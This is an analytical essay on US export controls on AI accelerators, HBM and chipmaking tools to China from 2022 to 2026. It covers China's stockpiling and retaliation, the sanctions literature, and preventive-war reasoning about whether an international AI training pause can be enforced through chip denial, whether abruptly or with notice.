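An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so 600,000 of them would provide about two-thirds as much compute as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. A government that thought it was about to lose its chance to keep up would presumably buy them.

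### Why Beijing might hold them back

One possible reason is to protect Chinese chip designers. They had plenty of customers in 2026, since Huawei had sold out of the 910C. But a company that can get Nvidia's chips will go on writing software for them, and Huawei's software is likely to improve faster if more people have to use it. The reported terms fit this motive, since they allow purchases of Nvidia's H200s for training, where Chinese chips have had the most trouble. In July, according to AsiaOne, officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for this purpose, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should give priority to Chinese processors for running models.

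The benefits of this kind of protection come slowly. By a rough calculation from Epoch AI's estimates, the refusal would have to raise Huawei's output in 2028 by about 60 per cent to win back 600,000 H100-equivalents in that year alone. That is out of reach as long as memory, rather than demand, limits what Huawei can make. In 2030, if Chinese memory makers do well, an increase of 5 per cent or less would be enough, and an increase of that size is quite plausible. Protecting Huawei therefore makes sense to a leader who thinks 2030 will be soon enough, but very little sense to one who expects AI to settle the balance of power by 2028.

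The news reports more often mention fear of dependence on American technology. Washington's reversals over the H20 gave Chinese officials good reason for that fear. But an accelerator keeps working after the seller stops selling. Buying 600,000 H200s would make China dependent mainly in that its companies would build their software and skills around the chips and want more of them later.

Leaders in a hurry would respond to an unreliable supplier by buying as much as they could before the next reversal. If Beijing refused to buy chips mainly because it feared dependence, then it expects the denial to last or return, but also expects to have time to build an alternative. The argument for a now-or-never incentive depends on leaders expecting denial and also believing they have too little time to build an alternative.

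Beijing may also be bargaining: by leaving the chips in a warehouse, it can suggest that the controls do little harm and hold out for something it wants more. Patel and colleagues report that in the 2025 trade talks China asked the United States to relax its restrictions on HBM, but did not ask for access to TSMC or for chip-printing machines. HBM would let Huawei make more accelerators, whereas finished H200s compete with Huawei's own, so the request is also consistent with protectionism.

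In the summer of 2025, when Beijing was discouraging companies from buying the H20, Patel and colleagues suspected that this might be "orchestrated brinkmanship" to obtain a better chip, or else a mistaken policy that Beijing would drop as soon as Huawei ran out of HBM. Events have only partly supported these explanations. The United States did offer a better chip, the H200, that December, but Beijing declined most of those too. When HBM became very scarce in 2026, the government let in tens of thousands of H200s but kept out hundreds of thousands.

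Of the three motives, bargaining is the least informative about how long leaders think they have. A government that expected the next few years to be decisive could still accept a delay of some months for a better deal. But this explanation becomes less convincing the longer the chips go unbought. After eleven months, the United States still barred sales of Blackwell accelerators, and China had gone without a large amount of compute.

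The motives can operate together, and the evidence does not clearly separate them. Protection probably explains the most, because it accounts for both the request for HBM and the rule that companies should run their models on Chinese chips. It also implies the longest time horizon.

Less reassuringly, Chinese leaders may have misjudged their position. They may believe that domestic accelerators are better or more plentiful than they are, or that AI matters less than American officials think. If so, a bad year for Huawei or a striking American advance could change their minds and end their patience. The approvals also come from a planning agency whose officials have their own reasons to favour Chinese suppliers, so the refusal may not reflect anyone's considered view of how AI will change the balance of power.

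### Companies in a hurry

While the government waited, Chinese companies tried to buy almost anything Nvidia was allowed to sell them. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards, at about $11,400 each, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The card is meant for powerful desktop computers and is much less suited to data centres than the H200, but it complies with the export rules. In total, Chinese customers ordered more than six million. Nvidia told partners they might get only 5 to 10 per cent of what they had asked for, and indicated that it could make at most three million cards for the world in 2027.

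These orders probably exaggerate demand, because a buyer who expects to receive a tenth of an order has good reason to order ten times what it needs. Even so, companies that line up to buy desktop cards are clearly short of compute, and the price of H200 servers is further evidence of a shortage.

Chinese technology companies are hurrying to buy chips mostly because they compete with each other. If ByteDance cannot serve its users this year, it may lose them to Alibaba, whatever happens between China and the United States. The company suffers all the harm of going without chips but only a small part of the national harm of relying on an American supplier. The government's position is nearly the reverse, because it matters little to the state which Chinese company wins. The companies' urgency is therefore poor evidence that the state, which alone could decide to blockade Taiwan, feels it is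 running out of time to act.

From 2022 to 2024 the interests of Chinese companies and the state coincided, so the difference between them was easy to overlook. Tools and HBM were useful to the companies that bought them and also helped China make its own accelerators. The state's chip fund also invested about $2 billion directly in CXMT, according to Patel and colleagues. The two interests conflict over finished accelerators, because each H200 that ByteDance installs may reduce its need for Ascend chips.

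The companies do have some influence, though. Their lobbying may well have led to the allowance for training and the deliveries in August. They also know more about the state of AI than most officials do. If their engineers came to believe that the next two years would be decisive, the leadership would probably hear about it.

So a notice period could have different effects depending on what the coalition threatens to cut off. If it announces limits on tools or HBM, it should expect both companies and the state to buy, as they did before. If it announces limits on finished accelerators, companies will want to rush to buy them, but the state might not let them. Beijing has been refusing chips that it could reasonably expect to get later. If it believed that none would be available after a certain date, it could approve the imports it has been blocking. Several hundred thousand accelerators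 are already just across the border from Shenzhen.

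## How sudden and expected restrictions compare

Chinese companies used most of the notice they got to buy more, until their own government began to hold them back. Comparing the US steps since 2022 gives a rough idea of whether notice also changes how that government reacts to a restriction. In the table, notice runs from the first credible sign of a step to its legal effect. The sizes are rough judgements of how much compute each step could deny China.

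| Step | Notice | Size | Room for a rush to buy | China's reaction within three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: accelerators and chipmaking tools | Days in law; five weeks from Nvidia's first disclosure | Very large | Only for slightly weaker accelerators | Complaint to the World Trade Organization |
| October 2023: those weaker accelerators | A month in law, cut to six days for Nvidia's main chips; a year from the 2022 rule | Large | Yes | Permits for graphite exports, three days later |
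| December 2024: HBM, more tools, 140 blacklisted firms | Five months from press reports | Large | Yes | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, a day later |
| January 2025: worldwide licensing of accelerators | Four months for most of it, a year for the rest | Very large, but never enforced | Yes | Protest |
| April 2025: the H20 | None | Large, but reversed in July | Little | None distinguishable from the tariff war |
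| September 2025: affiliates of blacklisted firms | None | Broad, and not limited to chips | No | Strictest rare-earth controls so far, ten days later |
| May 2026: guidance on Chinese firms' overseas units | None, though the underlying rule dates from 2023 | Fairly small | No | Criticism |
| November 2026: remote access, and chips for five countries | Three days; 90 for existing services | Fairly large | Very little | Threat of countermeasures; none apparent by early December |

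The table leaves out steps that loosened the controls. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the H200 to case-by-case licensing with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

The first rule came with more notice than its legal dates suggest. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dates the rule's release to 7 October 2022 and its formal publication to 13 October. But Nvidia had already disclosed on 31 August that it needed licences to sell its two best accelerators to China.

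The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule is the only step that Washington designed to take effect in stages. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it and until January 2026 for the rest, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The rule might have been a good test of phased tightening, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

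### Notice and retaliation

The length of the notice does not predict the reaction. Beijing retaliated fastest against the restrictions of October 2023 and December 2024, both of which it had seen coming. It had probably prepared the mineral measures it retaliated with in advance, so notice may help a target plan its retaliation as well as its purchases.

China's harshest response followed a restriction that the United States imposed without notice. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its blacklist to affiliates of some of the companies on it. Ten days later China announced rare-earth controls that covered products with even a trace of Chinese content. Baskaran (2025) notes in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* that the controls also gave China more leverage before a meeting between Xi and Trump, so the American rule may have been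 only part of the reason for them.

Both sides soon backed down. BIS suspended the affiliates rule until 9 November 2026 (BIS, 2025), and China agreed to license exports of rare earths and several other minerals, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that quick retaliation had worked.

### Why the December 2024 rule took so long

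Washington needs its allies' help to cut off China's access to chipmaking tools, so the Biden administration spent months negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan, as Stars and Stripes reported. The two governments accepted a ban on sending certain specialised parts to Chinese factories, but not the full American ban on servicing machines there, which would have required them to change their laws.

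Such talks are hard to keep secret because anyone who sees a draft can pass it on. These talks involved three governments, and the toolmakers, which had good reason to follow them, were lobbying officials and Congress in Washington. Officials and analysts told Stars and Stripes anonymously that the delay had let China stockpile the items the rule was going to restrict.

Restricting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) required less diplomacy, because American law already applied to the South Korean factories that made it. But Washington put the HBM restriction in the same package as the tool restrictions, so it seems that the HBM restriction was delayed while Washington waited for the Dutch and the Japanese. If BIS had issued it separately in the summer of 2024, Huawei would have had much less time to buy.

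Acting before allies do also leaves buyers time to stockpile chipmaking tools. The Netherlands and Japan followed the American restrictions of October 2022 only in 2023, and Chinese factories could buy from Dutch and Japanese firms in the meantime. Agreeing with allies first avoids this gap but gives buyers notice before the rule takes effect.

The negotiations also weakened the December 2024 rule. BIS left CXMT and several newer SMIC factories off the blacklist. Gregory Allen of CSIS objected that the United States had signalled its intention to cut China off, then left so many loopholes that it faced nearly all the policy's drawbacks for a fraction of the benefits. He made a similar complaint about the 2022 performance limits, which let Chinese companies keep buying accelerators almost as good as the banned ones for another year. A target that is clearly warned but can still buy through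 loopholes has a strong reason to feel threatened and a good opportunity to stockpile.

Accelerators are easier to restrict suddenly because Nvidia is an American company, so the US government can stop its sales without waiting for another country's parliament to act. How suddenly a coalition can act therefore depends partly on which part of the supply chain it wants to restrict.

### The rule of November 2026

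Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia's best accelerators by the hour in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, describes these companies as the dominant customers in South-East Asia's rental market. ByteDance's TikTok had approval for a project in Thailand worth about $25 billion.

On 16 November, BIS filed a rule to close this route, and the rule took effect on the 19th. According to Morrison Foerster, it has two main licence requirements. One applies to advanced accelerators and servers bound for any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The other applies to advanced accelerators bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which BIS considers likely smuggling routes, unless the buyer belongs to an American company.

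The threshold for "significant" compute is low. BIS sets it at 12 million in total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one. Since a frontier training run takes tens of thousands of accelerators, the rule covers many data centres too small to host one.

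The rule treats existing business more gently than new business:

- A data centre that was already providing this much compute to Chinese companies has 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027. If it continues without one, it may face restrictions on future chip purchases.
- Qualifying shipments that were already under way have 30 days to arrive, until 19 December.

The rule therefore takes effect abruptly for accelerators that data centres have not yet received and gradually for services they already provide. It also leaves little room for stockpiling. Unlike the December 2024 grace period, the 30 days cover only goods in transit, so buyers cannot use them to place new orders.

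The remote-access requirement does not cover HBM sold separately. This probably makes little difference, because data centre customers rent finished accelerators, and the December 2024 restriction on selling HBM to China is a separate control.

Lawyers at Morrison Foerster write that people had generally anticipated some of the changes but not others. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes an earlier hint, guidance of 31 May in which BIS reminded exporters that they needed a licence to ship advanced accelerators to a Chinese company's overseas units. A Chinese company could have guessed then that rented compute would be next, but it could hardly have known the date or the threshold.

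### Companies stopped before they had to

Several firms cut supply further or sooner than the rule required. Nvidia announced a halt to licensed sales to China on 17 November and had no current plans to resume them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The halt probably did China little harm at first, because Beijing was already keeping most H200s out, but it meant that direct and rented supply both shrank in the same week.

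By the end of the month, Nvidia had also told its partners that it was temporarily suspending server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to an industry insider quoted in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) adds that Dell and Supermicro had reportedly told customers in those countries that they could not ship servers already on order. Banks were reportedly holding back loans for data centres with Chinese tenants.

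In 1941, officials turned Roosevelt's freeze into an embargo within days. In 2026, companies and lenders afraid of breaking the law had a similar effect. A coalition that writes a 90-day transition into its rules cannot be sure the target will get 90 days.

Rental prices suggest that some Chinese customers lost compute almost at once. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, cites an index from Liquid Compute, a New York start-up. The hourly rent for a B300, Nvidia's top accelerator, fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. Liquid Compute's chief executive said that Asian data centres with Chinese customers were trying to sell spare capacity to Americans.

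This is weak evidence, since it comes from one firm, and the rent was still 58 per cent higher than a year earlier. But the price of a B300 server on Shenzhen's grey market had reached as much as $3.4 million. Falling rents outside China and very high prices inside it are what one would expect if the rule was beginning to separate the two markets.

Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company is still allowed to build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. They also estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, enough to power roughly a million H100s with their servers and cooling. This estimate may be too high, because their firm has long argued for stricter controls and some of the servers in the trade statistics they cite don't contain accelerators. But if even half that amount reached China, the legal size of each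 step in the table overstates what China lost.

### Beijing's threat and what followed

A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson responded on 17 November that China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", but that the ministry hoped to resolve the dispute through consultation (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The same day, the foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

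Two days later, as the rule took effect, Xi hosted Trump in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports hand-holding and a brief hug, but no settlement over AI chips or export controls.

China then passed up an easy way to retaliate. Its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, suspended for a year under the truce, would have returned on 28 November if the ministry had done nothing. Instead, the ministry extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called this a sign of "goodwill and flexibility". A separate ban on exports to American military users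 stayed in force.

The extension was also much shorter than the last one. Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) think its length roughly matches the time left in the trade truce, which the two governments must renew by 10 January. If those talks fail, China can let the ban return about two weeks later. The 90 days for data centres end three weeks after that, so both governments will still have something to offer when they negotiate.

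On 1 December, China's commerce ministry again complained about American export controls, in response to a US advisory about the risks of doing business in China. Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026) mentions no countermeasure. China did not seem to have carried out its threat by early December.

The truce had not stopped Beijing from retaliating against other American steps earlier in the year, which makes its restraint in November harder to explain. In June it put export controls on ten US companies after the Pentagon added names to its list of Chinese military companies, according to CNA's *China imposes export controls on 10 US companies* (2026). In August it responded to measures by two US agencies with steps that included tighter controls on exports of drone parts. The commerce ministry called that response "generally restrained"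 and promised more if new restrictions followed, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026).

One explanation is that Chinese leaders blamed part of the US government rather than Trump. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), said officials in Beijing attributed the new rule to divisions inside the administration and regarded Trump as Xi's best option. BIS (2026) gave them some reason to think so when it stated in a press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

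Chinese leaders also had reason to expect worse. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told the same outlet that Beijing sensed "a storm coming", because Democrats in the new Congress would press for stricter controls from January. American lawmakers were already trying to add export controls to the annual defence bill, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026).

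Beijing appears to have tried to stay on good terms with the one person who could stop the next restriction, although a government that expects its position to worsen might be tempted to act before January. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are preparing to manage without American chips. The industry insider quoted by Yicai Global expects them to build next year's data centres with domestic servers, even if this is slower and less profitable.

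### No sign of a link to military pressure

The reactions in the table are all economic or diplomatic. The official statements and news reports on these steps discuss minerals, tariffs, loans and summits, and none links the pace of a chip restriction to military pressure on Taiwan or anywhere else.

A careful test would compare China's military activity in the weeks after each step, but other events would make the results hard to interpret. About a week after the December 2024 rule, for example, China sent an unusually large number of ships into the waters around Taiwan. Taiwan's president had just stopped in Hawaii and Guam on a Pacific tour, which is a much more likely reason than the HBM restrictions.

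### What eight steps can show

The steps in the table differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of speed. The affiliates rule was sudden, but it also covered much more than chips, and its breadth may explain the harsh response better than its timing. The H20 requirement was just as sudden but covered only one product.

China's means of retaliating also grew over the period. It introduced its main mineral controls only in 2023, so it may have responded mildly in October 2022 only because it had fewer options then. This would make later restrictions look more provocative than earlier ones, whatever their pace.

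Trade talks may have shaped the reactions most. In April 2025 the two countries were raising tariffs on each other, in October they were about to negotiate, and in November 2026 they had a truce to protect. The two most comparable restrictions are the HBM restriction, which China had expected, and the H20 requirement four months later, which it had far less reason to expect. Both limited the supply of accelerators. But an outgoing president imposed the first and his successor imposed the second during a tariff war, so even comparing these two reveals little about how speed affects reactions.

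The last row is also incomplete, because the three months after the November rule end on 19 February 2027. If the truce collapses in January, China may still respond sharply to a rule it had tolerated for two months.

Advance notice of restrictions had a much more visible effect on how much China had in stock than on how angry or hurried Beijing was.

### Trade under the threat of sanctions

Research on economic sanctions covers many more cases, though few of them resemble chip denial. In *The Impact of Economic Sanctions on International Trade*, Sylvanus Afesorgbor (2019) compared trade under threatened sanctions with trade under imposed ones. He used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. He tested whether actual trade departed from the prediction when one country threatened the other with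 sanctions or imposed them.

Afesorgbor found that imposed sanctions reduced trade but threatened sanctions increased it. He attributes the increase to buyers stockpiling while they still can. The Chinese rush for Samsung's HBM fits this pattern. However, his result is an average over whole economies, so a coalition can't use it to estimate how much of one scarce component a target would manage to buy.

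Threats also have an advantage that trade figures do not capture. Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that governments that give in often do so while sanctions are still only a threat. If so, studies that count only imposed sanctions miss many successes.

Advance notice of a restriction lets the target concede or prepare before it takes effect. The target's choice depends partly on whether there is anything to concede. The US chip controls did not come with a demand that China could meet to have them lifted, so Chinese buyers could use the notice only to stockpile and adapt.

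### The case for cutting supply at once

The best-known advice on speed is to impose sanctions at full strength from the start, as Gary Hufbauer and his co-authors recommend in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007). They argue that gradual sanctions give the target time to find other suppliers and allies, and its leaders time to rally the public. China's purchases of tools and HBM are a good example of this kind of adjustment.

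Their evidence is less clear than their advice. They studied 174 cases, going back to the First World War, and judged about a third of them at least partly successful. Successful sanctions tended to be shorter, but governments usually lift sanctions once they succeed, so success may explain the shorter duration. Duration also doesn't show how suddenly sanctions began, since a government can impose them all at once and keep them for decades.

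Other scholars dispute the success rate. Robert Pape, in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), reviewed 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition of the book and accepted only five. He thought that in many of the others, force had decided the outcome or the target had never really conceded.

Full-strength sanctions could be more dangerous even if they win more concessions, because a method that makes some targets give way could make others attack. Hufbauer and his co-authors measured whether the target changed its policy. The 1941 oil cut-off against Japan was about as sudden as sanctions can be, and Japan went to war four months later.

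### Sanctions that smooth a shift of power

Daniel McCormack and Henry Pascoe's *Sanctions and Preventive War* (2017) models the risk of war directly. In the model, sanctions can avert a preventive war by smoothing the shift of power that would have caused it. Moderate sanctions lower the risk, while weak or very destructive ones raise it.

Krainin's test from the theory of preventive war helps show why. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from McCormack and Pascoe. Two rivals each have a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today, but one is rising and will have a 90 per cent chance next year. War destroys a fifth of the benefits and the discount factor is 0.95, so the threshold is again 0.25. The declining state can impose sanctions that slow its rival's rise.

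| Sanctions on the rising state | Its chance of winning next year | Score of the state that loses ground | Above 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.355 | Yes |
| Weak | 0.85 | 0.95 × 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.308 | Yes |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.070 | No |
| Very destructive | 0.1 | 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.355 | Yes, for the sanctioned state |

With moderate sanctions, neither side loses enough power to make war worthwhile. Very destructive sanctions reverse the shift in power, so the sanctioned state now expects to decline and has a reason to strike first. Weak sanctions leave most of the original danger in place, and could add to it by reducing trade for both sides, which makes peace less valuable.

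The place of chip denial in this table depends on how the balance of power would have shifted without it. If China was going to overtake the United States, moderate denial might keep the two roughly level. If China was behind in AI and not catching up, the same denial would push it further behind and give it the motive to act early. During a pause, a state that kept training after everyone else stopped would be gaining on the others, so denial that only prevented that gain would count as moderate.

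In this model, how much power sanctions shift matters more than how suddenly a government announces them. Restrictions on chipmaking tools take years to have their full effect, so an abrupt one could shift power more gradually than a restriction on rented compute that the coalition announced a year ahead.

In the model, a coalition also has one reason to proceed in steps. Nobody knows how much compute separates a moderate cut from a destructive one, so a coalition that tightens gradually can stop when it sees signs of desperation. But stockpiling delays those signs. The HBM restriction took between one and two years to cause an acute shortage, and the United States introduced several more restrictions in that time. A coalition that judges each step by its immediate effect could easily go too far before the target feels the first step.

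## Pacing the cut for a pause that is meant to end

Chip denial can enforce a temporary pause only if it reduces the target's compute in less time than the pause lasts. It must work much faster than that to matter for most of the pause.

Several of the US restrictions would have been too slow for a short pause. The December 2024 HBM restriction took one to two years to cause an acute shortage, so the worst of the shortage would have come late in a two-year pause. Restrictions on chipmaking tools would slow the target's growth over five years without stopping it, as they have slowed SMIC's. To enforce a short pause, a coalition would have to cut off finished accelerators and rented compute.

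### Pauses of two and five years

The hypothetical target from the stockpile example starts with 100 units of compute, imports 60 a year, and doubles its imports if it gets a year's notice. Suppose the coalition stops its own frontier training on the day it announces the pause and cuts off the target's chips either that day or a year later. The table shows the total compute the target can use during the pause, where one unit running for one year counts as 1. Each percentage is relative to the total under free access.

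| Target | Two-year pause | Five-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Never cut off | 316 | 1,128 |
| Cut off at once | 200 (37% less) | 500 (56% less) |
| A year's notice, imports doubled | 371 (18% more) | 914 (19% less) |
| A year's notice, imports held at 60 | 286 (10% less) | 707 (37% less) |

If the coalition gives a year's notice and the target rushes to buy, the target gets more compute over a two-year pause than if the coalition had never stopped selling. The target's stock drops below the free-access level only about 22 months after the announcement, so it is below that level for less than two months. In the five-year pause, the same notice removes about two-thirds of the effect.

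If the target doubles its imports during the notice period, advance notice of the cut defeats its purpose once it takes up about three-tenths of the pause. That is seven months for a two-year pause and nineteen months for a five-year one. If the target triples its imports, four or five months of notice are enough to defeat the purpose of a two-year pause. The HBM restriction came about five months after the first press report, and Samsung's Chinese customers seem to have far more than tripled their usual purchases in the last few weeks before it.

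The bottom row separates the effect of the notice from the effect of the rush to import, and each adds about the same amount to the target's compute. A coalition that gives a year's notice but holds imports at their old level therefore prevents about half of that increase, and still reduces the target's compute, even within two years.

### What the target can train anyway

A smaller stock of chips may still allow frontier training, so how much the denial achieves depends on where the pause sets its limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, propose a very low limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model.

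By their figures, 100,000 H100s would reach the limit in less than three hours, and 10,000 would take little more than a day. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, would take about three and a half hours. No cut in the supply of new chips, however sudden, can prevent a run that short. The draft treaty therefore relies mainly on inspectors inside data centres, and uses chip denial to keep states outside it from building up the means to break the ban.

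Chip denial helps more when a pause sets a higher limit on training runs. A run a thousand times larger would take the same data centre nearly five months, and a target with half as many accelerators would need twice as long. Chip denial alone therefore suits a pause that forbids only the largest models.

### If the coalition promises to restore supply

Krainin's test for preventive war suggests that a target that expects its chips back in two years often has no less reason to act now than one that expects to lose them for good. He proved his result only for shifts of power that persist, so applying it to one that peaks and then reverses is an inference.

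Under the test, peace cannot last if the score for any one future year is above the threshold. Suppose again that the coalition's chance of winning a war is 0.3 today, the discount factor is 0.95 and the threshold is 0.25. The pause raises that chance to 0.7 by year two, but it falls back to 0.3 by year five.

- At the peak in year two, the score is 0.95² × 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.332, which is above the threshold.
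- After the reversal in year five, it is 0.95⁵ × 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.068, which is far below.

The low score in year five does not cancel the high one in year two, because at its peak the coalition could fight, or threaten to, and secure a permanent gain before its advantage faded. A promise that the advantage will fade later does not prevent this.

So the promised end helps only if the peak is low, or if something stops the coalition from turning its temporary advantage into a lasting one. In this example, a peak of 0.6 in year two scores 0.242, just under the threshold. A five-year pause delays the peak, which makes it easier to accept, so a peak of 0.7 in year five also scores 0.242. But the coalition would have three more years to build its lead, and even a peak of 0.72 would be too high.

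Restoring supply also seems unlikely to reverse the shift. In the compute example, a target that is cut off at once falls from 20 per cent of the rival's compute to 5 per cent in two years, mostly because the rival doubles its stock every year. If the coalition then lets the target import 60 units a year again, after one year the target has 160 units and the rival has 4,000, so the target's share has fallen further, to 4 per cent. To regain its 20 per cent on the day the pause ended, the target would have needed 300 more units, or five years' imports.

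A coalition that wants the shift to reverse would therefore have to restrain itself too. If it kept its own stock at 500 units during the pause, the target would keep its 20 per cent without importing anything. Halting the coalition's training would also help, provided the target can check it, because accelerators that only run existing models probably add less to a state's power than those training better ones. In this example, the coalition's growth matters more to the target than the pace of the cut.

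All of this assumes that the target believes the pause will end. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives an outsider little reason to believe that, because it has no end date. They suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent years solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend) and agree on methods that work, which they think could take decades. A fixed date is easier to believe because anyone can see whether the coalition has kept to it. But the date may arrive before the safety tests are ready, and the coalition would then have to either break its promise by extending the pause or end the pause without the tests.

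The coalition would also be tempted to break the promise when its advantage was greatest, since it would then be the side that expects to decline. In the example, the target's chance of winning is due to rise from 0.3 back to 0.7 over three years, which gives the coalition a score of 0.95³ × 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.300, also above the threshold. But the coalition would hardly need a war, because it could keep much of its advantage by not reopening supply. The target can work this out before the pause begins.

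### The case for an abrupt start

An abrupt start leaves the target with the smallest stock and gives its buyers no time to rush their orders. It also shortens the uncertainty, because the target's leaders can count what they have on the first day instead of spending a year guessing how far the next step will go. It is the only option in the table that takes away more than a tenth of the target's compute during a two-year pause.

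The practical objection is that a pause is hard to impose by surprise, because several governments first have to agree on it, pass laws and train inspectors. Scher and colleagues sketch a path to their treaty that starts with a joint declaration by the United States and China, followed by two stages of disclosures and trial inspections before any ban takes effect. The coalition can keep the date of the cut secret but probably can't hide that one is coming, so a state that planned to stay outside the treaty could start buying chips at the first stage.

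A more serious objection applies if the surprise succeeds. The target's decline then starts immediately, and in the preventive-war model a decline already under way is what can make force worthwhile this year but not next. The target has had no time to look for alternatives and may not know whether the cut is the coalition's whole plan or the first part of something worse. A coalition could reduce that danger by publishing its terms on the day of the cut, including what the target would have to do to get its chips back.

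### The case for a phased start

A phased start gives the target time to bargain and adapt, and reduces the shock on any one day. Phasing is more useful in a pause than it was under the US controls, because the target can concede by joining the treaty. Under the draft treaty, members keep their accelerators and can buy more, subject to inspection, and only outsiders lose access. Drezner's finding that governments often give in while sanctions are still a threat would then be a reason to give notice.

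But a target that has already decided to refuse also gains by appearing to consider the offer, because it can keep buying chips while the talks last. The coalition cannot easily tell whether a target is stalling or seriously considering the offer. In the worked example, the target with notice is strongest on the day the cut takes effect, so if the talks fail, they fail when it has the most compute and its position is about to weaken.

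How much notice the target needs depends on how it would use the time. A few months may be enough to negotiate terms for joining. Building a domestic supply of HBM takes years, so the target could not do it within any notice period that left a two-year pause intact. This favours notice that is long enough for the target to decide whether to join but too short for it to build a large stockpile, if the coalition can find such a length.

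### The stock nobody can count

The coalition may also come to feel that it must act now or never. A state that arms openly will avoid investments that would provoke its rival to attack. But if the rival might not detect an investment, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the shift in power as an accomplished fact. The rival knows this, and may strike without conclusive evidence (Debs and Monteiro, 2014, *Known Unknowns*).

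A stockpile of unknown size could have the same effect on a coalition that has stopped its own training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives an idea of how much is unknown. It reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. It had located the data centres that hold about 15 per cent of the total, though it was looking only for large ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have been smuggled into China.

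That range makes a large difference if the limit on training is low. A hidden cluster of 100,000 accelerators could break the 10²⁴ limit in an afternoon, so a coalition that waited for proof would get it too late. Advance notice of a cut makes the problem worse, because the target buys more chips than it would before an abrupt cut and the coalition knows less about where they have gone.

The comparison with secret weapons programmes is imperfect. Most accelerators do ordinary commercial work, so owning many of them is poor evidence of a plan to train anything forbidden. The coalition also has an easier option if it fears hidden chips: it can give up the pause and start training again. That seems more likely than a strike, and it would defeat the pause without force.

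The draft treaty still allows for force. Its members may take "Protective Actions" against anyone, inside or outside the treaty, on credible evidence of a forbidden project. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of accelerators and military attacks on data centres, and they are a last resort after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A target of chip denial that reads this clause learns that its stockpile may also expose it to military attack.

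Debs and Monteiro's argument also applies to the coalition's own preparations. If a coalition plans a chip cut-off in secret and imposes it overnight, the target faces a sudden shift in power that it could not see coming. A target that knows the coalition prefers surprise has reason to stockpile constantly and to treat ambiguous signs as the start of a cut-off. CXMT did something like this in 2024, when it bought years' worth of tools to prepare for a blacklisting that did not come.

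### What the published proposals provide for

Proposals for a pause differ widely in how much they rely on chip denial. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans for international agreements on AI. Three would control exports of accelerators, two would cap their global production, and only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict outsiders' use of rented compute. Seven include a register of where the chips are.

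The draft treaty also goes furthest on states that do not join. Members would normally refuse to sell these states accelerators or the tools to make them, and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips. Non-members could still rent compute inside member countries, under monitoring, though Scher and colleagues mention banning this as a further step. They expect the United States and China to lead the coalition together, so the targets they have in mind are much weaker than China and own far fewer accelerators. Their plan therefore offers little guidance on denying chips to a state that already has a million accelerators.

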